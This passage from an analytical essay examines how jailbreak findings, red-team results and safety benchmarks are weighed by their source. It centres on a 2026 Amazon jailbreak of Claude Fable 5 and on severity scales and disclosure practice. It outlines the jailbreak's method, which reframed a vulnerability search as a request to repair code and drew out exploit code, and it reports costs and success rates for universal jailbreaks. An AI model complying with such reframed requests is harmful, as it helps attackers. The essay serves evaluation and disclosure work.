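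Neither ranking estimates how often ordinary users cause harm, because neither is based on a sample of their prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that its safety grades share this limit because its prompts are artificial, not recorded from malicious or vulnerable users. It also warns that the results have substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, the judge's errors and variation in a system's replies to the same prompt.

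Finally, the index can't be used as an attack success rate, because a model also scores higher for answering harmless requests. This is sensible, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. But suppose the index were an average in which the refusal rate on harmful requests counted twice as much as the answer rate on harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, and so would a model that refused 90% and answered 88%, even though the second would comply with ten times as many harmful requests. Someone choosing a model for a public service would want to see the two rates separately.

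## How developers, evaluators and governments weigh findings by source

Someone deciding whether to release or withdraw a model usually has results from several sources, and these results can't be converted into one another. A developer might have a forecast based on ordinary traffic, a failure rate on prompts that made an older model fail, and a report from one outsider who got past the safeguards. Which of these matters most depends partly on who is deciding.

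### System cards and release decisions

OpenAI's recent system cards combine replays of ordinary conversations with curated difficult prompts. The company warns that the difficult prompts don't represent average use. Anthropic tests each new Claude model in situations that Petri generates. Of these sources, only the replays are designed to estimate how often a failure will occur in use.

Developers' formal rules for release are mostly about severe risks, such as cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes the usual sequence in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer identifies a severe risk and sets a capability threshold for it. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold and could enable serious harm, the developer adds safeguards. Attacks by skilled testers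 then matter because they show whether the safeguards hold. A rise in how often the model invents facts wouldn't cross this kind of threshold, even if millions of users noticed it.

Developers still have to judge how good each piece of evidence is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that evaluations differ greatly in cost and strength of evidence, and that limited resources affect which ones developers choose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Without a numerical threshold, readers of a system card may learn that a red team succeeded, but not how much more success would have delayed the release.

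### A jailbreak that took a model offline

In June 2026, a single outside finding led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given a few trusted partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way to get help that its safeguards were meant to block.

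*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary. The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, then barred it from letting any foreign national use either model without permission. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

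The security specialist Katie Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her account. The researchers gave Fable 5 software with known flaws. The model refused to look for security problems but agreed to repair the code, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

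Neither side disputed that the model had done this. They disagreed about how much it would help an attacker.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, emphasised who had found the jailbreak, calling the finder "a highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The government also weighed which model had failed. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

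ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic described the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic officials argued that other models could easily do the same work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar point and asking the government to lift the controls.

Small gaps in safeguards are so common that finding one is weak evidence of a larger one. This weakens the best argument for the government's response, which is that a small gap in a very capable model might be a sign of a serious one. Suppose that testers would find a minor bypass in 99% of systems with a serious gap and in 90% of systems without one. Finding a minor bypass is then only 1.1 times as likely if there is a serious gap, so someone who was 10% confident of a serious gap should become about 11% confident. Even a 10%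 chance might justify keeping such a model off the market, but in that case the government had equally good reason to object before the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that the government hadn't objected.

Distrust also affected how officials read the finding. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had already threatened export controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic first responded to Amazon's report by saying there was no real issue. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it.

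Anthropic later tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Several less capable models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. This is the right comparison, since an attacker gains little from a bypass that only unlocks what other models already provide. But Anthropic had a great deal to lose from a different result, and it doesn't report how many attempts each model needed.

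Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had said that no meaningful fix was possible and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that this specific technique couldn't be fixed, though the additional flags suggest she was right that trying would make the model less useful to defenders.

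The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he didn't say whether the original finding was serious.

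The people and companies involved had interests that affect how credible their claims are. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. This makes it less likely that Amazon exaggerated to hurt Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that the flaw was dangerous. At least five other companies also called officials, but if they were relying on Amazon's report, their calls added almost no evidence. Moussouris was reviewing the report for Anthropic, and an official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", but neither fact affects whether a weaker model can find the same flaws. Credentials and loyalties mattered so much partly because few people could examine the report.

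### Anthropic's severity scale

A few days after the controls ended, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported, the company published a draft scale for comparing jailbreaks. It is working on the scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, or informational, to CJS-4, or critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four axes:

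| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many attacks and targets | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, with little skill needed from the user | Turning the technique into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries |
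| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0.

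A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's draft describes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero for capability gain.

By this rule, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. Anthropic has therefore proposed a scale that supports its own side of the June dispute. The rule is still reasonable, and Amazon is helping to draft the scale. But a government that disagreed in June would have good reason to want someone else to measure capability gain.

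### When only the source changes

Discoverability directly scores an aspect of provenance. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponisation. Its total is

$$S = 3 + 2 + 2 + D = 7 + D$$

where $D$ is the discoverability score. The text and the model's replies are the same in each of these cases:

| How the jailbreak came to light | Discoverability |
|---|---|
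| A specialist finds it after four months and tells only the developer | Zero |
| A user posts it on a public forum | Full score |
| A trusted researcher finds it in ten minutes and tells only the developer | Unclear |

The public version can therefore get a higher severity level than the specialist's, although both show the same weakness. This makes sense for a measure of danger, because far more attackers can use a public technique. It also means a developer has to rescore a finding if somebody leaks it.

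A finder's reputation can make a report more credible while lowering the severity rating of the technique it describes. Sacks treated Amazon's standing as a reason to take the jailbreak seriously. On Anthropic's scale, a technique can score lower if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. These judgements are compatible because the government was deciding whether to believe the report, while the scale measures how soon criminals might use the technique.

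The third case is unclear because the draft gives a full score to techniques that are very easy to find, but a zero to those that need months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's technique was simple and came from a trusted partner, so both rules could apply. Ease of finding should probably take priority, because other people can find a simple technique even if the first finder keeps it confidential. If 1,000 people experiment with a model in a month and each has a 0.1% chance of finding the technique, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

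### Scales that treat the source differently

The severity score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* doesn't use the source at all. Its formula is

$$10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)$$

where $V$ and $M$ are the shares of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, $R$ is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and $F$ is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an output quality of 80% scores 6.95. It would score the same whether it was on the front page of a forum or in a locked drawer.

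In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as grading capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. These criteria resemble three of Anthropic's axes, but two organisations with similar criteria could still rate the same jailbreak differently if only one of them counts how widely the technique has spread.

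According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, CVSS scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether they can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and adopted a decision method that considers more context. Jailbreak scores could also miss context, since a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers.

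MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels research demonstrations separately from real incidents. Under such labels, Amazon's finding would be a demonstration, even though the government treated it as urgent. A real incident is much better evidence that somebody wants to use an attack and can make it work outside a laboratory. But the label "demonstration" isn't evidence that an attack is rare or harmless, since criminals may already be using it unnoticed.

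### The cost of breaking a system

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures how expensive it is to find a working jailbreak. For the first edition, prepared in July 2026, the team combined 67 simple techniques into complete attacks. Most of the techniques came from papers, code repositories and online communities. The team adapted them instead of copying them because it expected developers to have blocked the exact texts.

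The team tried each attack on 8 harmful requests in each of five fields, including chemistry and cybersecurity. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a field, the team tried it on another 24, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together:

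| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost for Grok fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

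The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. But both kinds of attack tended to succeed against the same models in the same fields. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with the five fields. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points stronger but didn't reveal new kinds of weakness. That is true of this experiment, but the expert had to use the same 67 techniques as the random search. An expert who could invent new techniques might have found other weaknesses.

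The clean results for Claude and GPT are also weaker than they look, because the automated judge was strict. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If these error rates apply, an attack that truly works on 90% of requests would be expected to score

$$0.764 \times 0.90 + 0.023 \times 0.10 \approx 69\%$$

and so would usually miss the 75% bar. To reach 75% on average, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests. The team says that missed successes don't change the ranking of the models, which is plausible because the gap between them is so large. But "no universal jailbreak found" doesn't rule out one that works nine times out of ten.

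The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often the best way to break a well-defended system. The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures are useful for comparing models but not as actual prices.

### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case, a developer can estimate harm from the effort red-teamers needed to get past the safeguards. To do this, the developer has to account for how many people would attempt the harm, how many would keep trying long enough to get past the safeguards, and how much the model's help would improve their chances.

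Suppose that 1,000 people a year want a model's help with a particular kind of attack. Red-teamers need 40 hours to find a jailbreak, and the developer estimates that 5% of these people would put in that much work. If the model's help raises each person's chance of carrying out an attack by 0.2 percentage points, the expected number of extra attacks is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.002 = 0.1 \text{ per year}$$

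Now suppose somebody posts the jailbreak and the developer takes a month to block it. About 83 of the 1,000 people would try during that month, and nearly all would get past the safeguards. The expected number of extra attacks from that month is about 0.17, which is more than in a full year if attackers have to find the jailbreak themselves. The time a developer takes to fix a public jailbreak can therefore matter as much as the time experts took to find it.

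These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. Nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers, and an estimate ten times too low makes the final figure ten times too low. The time red-teamers needed may also be a poor guide to the time a criminal would need. Timm and colleagues note that a full safety case requires deep risk modelling and stringent testing, and offer their standard only as a minimum. Even so, critics can see which assumption to challenge when the steps are written out, which they can't do when given only a severity level of 3.

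### Independence and disclosure

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* sorts evaluators by their independence from the developer. First-party evaluators work for the company, second-party evaluators have a contract with it, and third-party evaluators have no such relationship. Many evaluators are hard to place. FAR.AI publishes rankings that can embarrass developers, but it also tests unreleased models for many of them. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors as well as a partner with early access to Mythos.

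Independence mainly affects whether evaluators will report what they find, not how well they find it. A developer's own staff may know far more about where a system is weak. A developer's report of a serious failure in its own system is usually quite credible because the company had good reason to hide it, but a report of no failures needs more support.

Contracts can also keep failures from the public. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure.

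This weakens the evidence from silence. Suppose that a bounty has a 72% chance of finding a universal jailbreak if one exists, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic's first classifier bounty, but that the public hears about only a quarter of such discoveries. The chance of a public report is then 18%. Hearing nothing favours "no such jailbreak" by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.18} \approx 1.2$$

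instead of the 3.6 that would apply if the developer published every discovery.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, but it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because of the pressure it faced in June, not because cyber risks are more serious than biological ones.

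Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. A developer may also worry that acknowledging a report creates evidence for a later lawsuit.

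Longpre and Appel recommend that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. They also propose a standard report that lists the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. Reports of harmful outputs would also include statistics on how often the output appears for relevant prompts. Such a report would give others much of the provenance they need to judge a finding.

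A standard report doesn't have to include the attack itself, and there are good reasons to leave it out. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public leaderboard report and gave the companies the full version before publication so they could correct factual errors and improve security. Government bodies, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request the full version. Other readers can examine the method and the judge's error rates, but they can't check whether the 385 jailbreaks of Grok are 385 different ideas.

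A finding whose prompts are withheld carries more weight if someone with no stake in the result has rerun the test. An outside institute could publish the number of attempts, the number of successes and the model version without revealing the prompts. In June, most people could rely only on Amazon's reputation on one side and a reviewer chosen by Anthropic on the other.

### Who should set severity

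Anthropic wants developers to agree on a common scale with advice from governments and researchers, and says that strong regulation should eventually apply the same rules to every frontier developer. Developers have some good arguments for taking a leading role, since they can test a jailbreak on unreleased models and often know how hard it will be to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Google relies instead on its products' reporting tools. The two researchers tried these tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad response.

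Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but object to developers grading reports about their own models. A company that advertises its models' resistance to attack has an incentive to rate a successful attack as minor. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the published statistics would include it. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and allow publication after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

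Outside researchers have interests too. A severe rating can bring a larger bounty or more attention, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will have a credibility problem, and suggests that the work belongs with a rival scheme from the security organisation OWASP. The author discloses being a founding member of that scheme. An appeals process would help with both biased researchers and biased companies, provided the expert doesn't depend on either for work.

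Governments can also test models themselves. After the June dispute, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses (Fortune, 2026). In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing what advanced American models can do in cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Tests of hacking ability measure what a model could do for an attacker, not whether its safeguards would stop the attacker. To settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5, officials would also need to test the safeguards and check whether weaker models could do the same thing.
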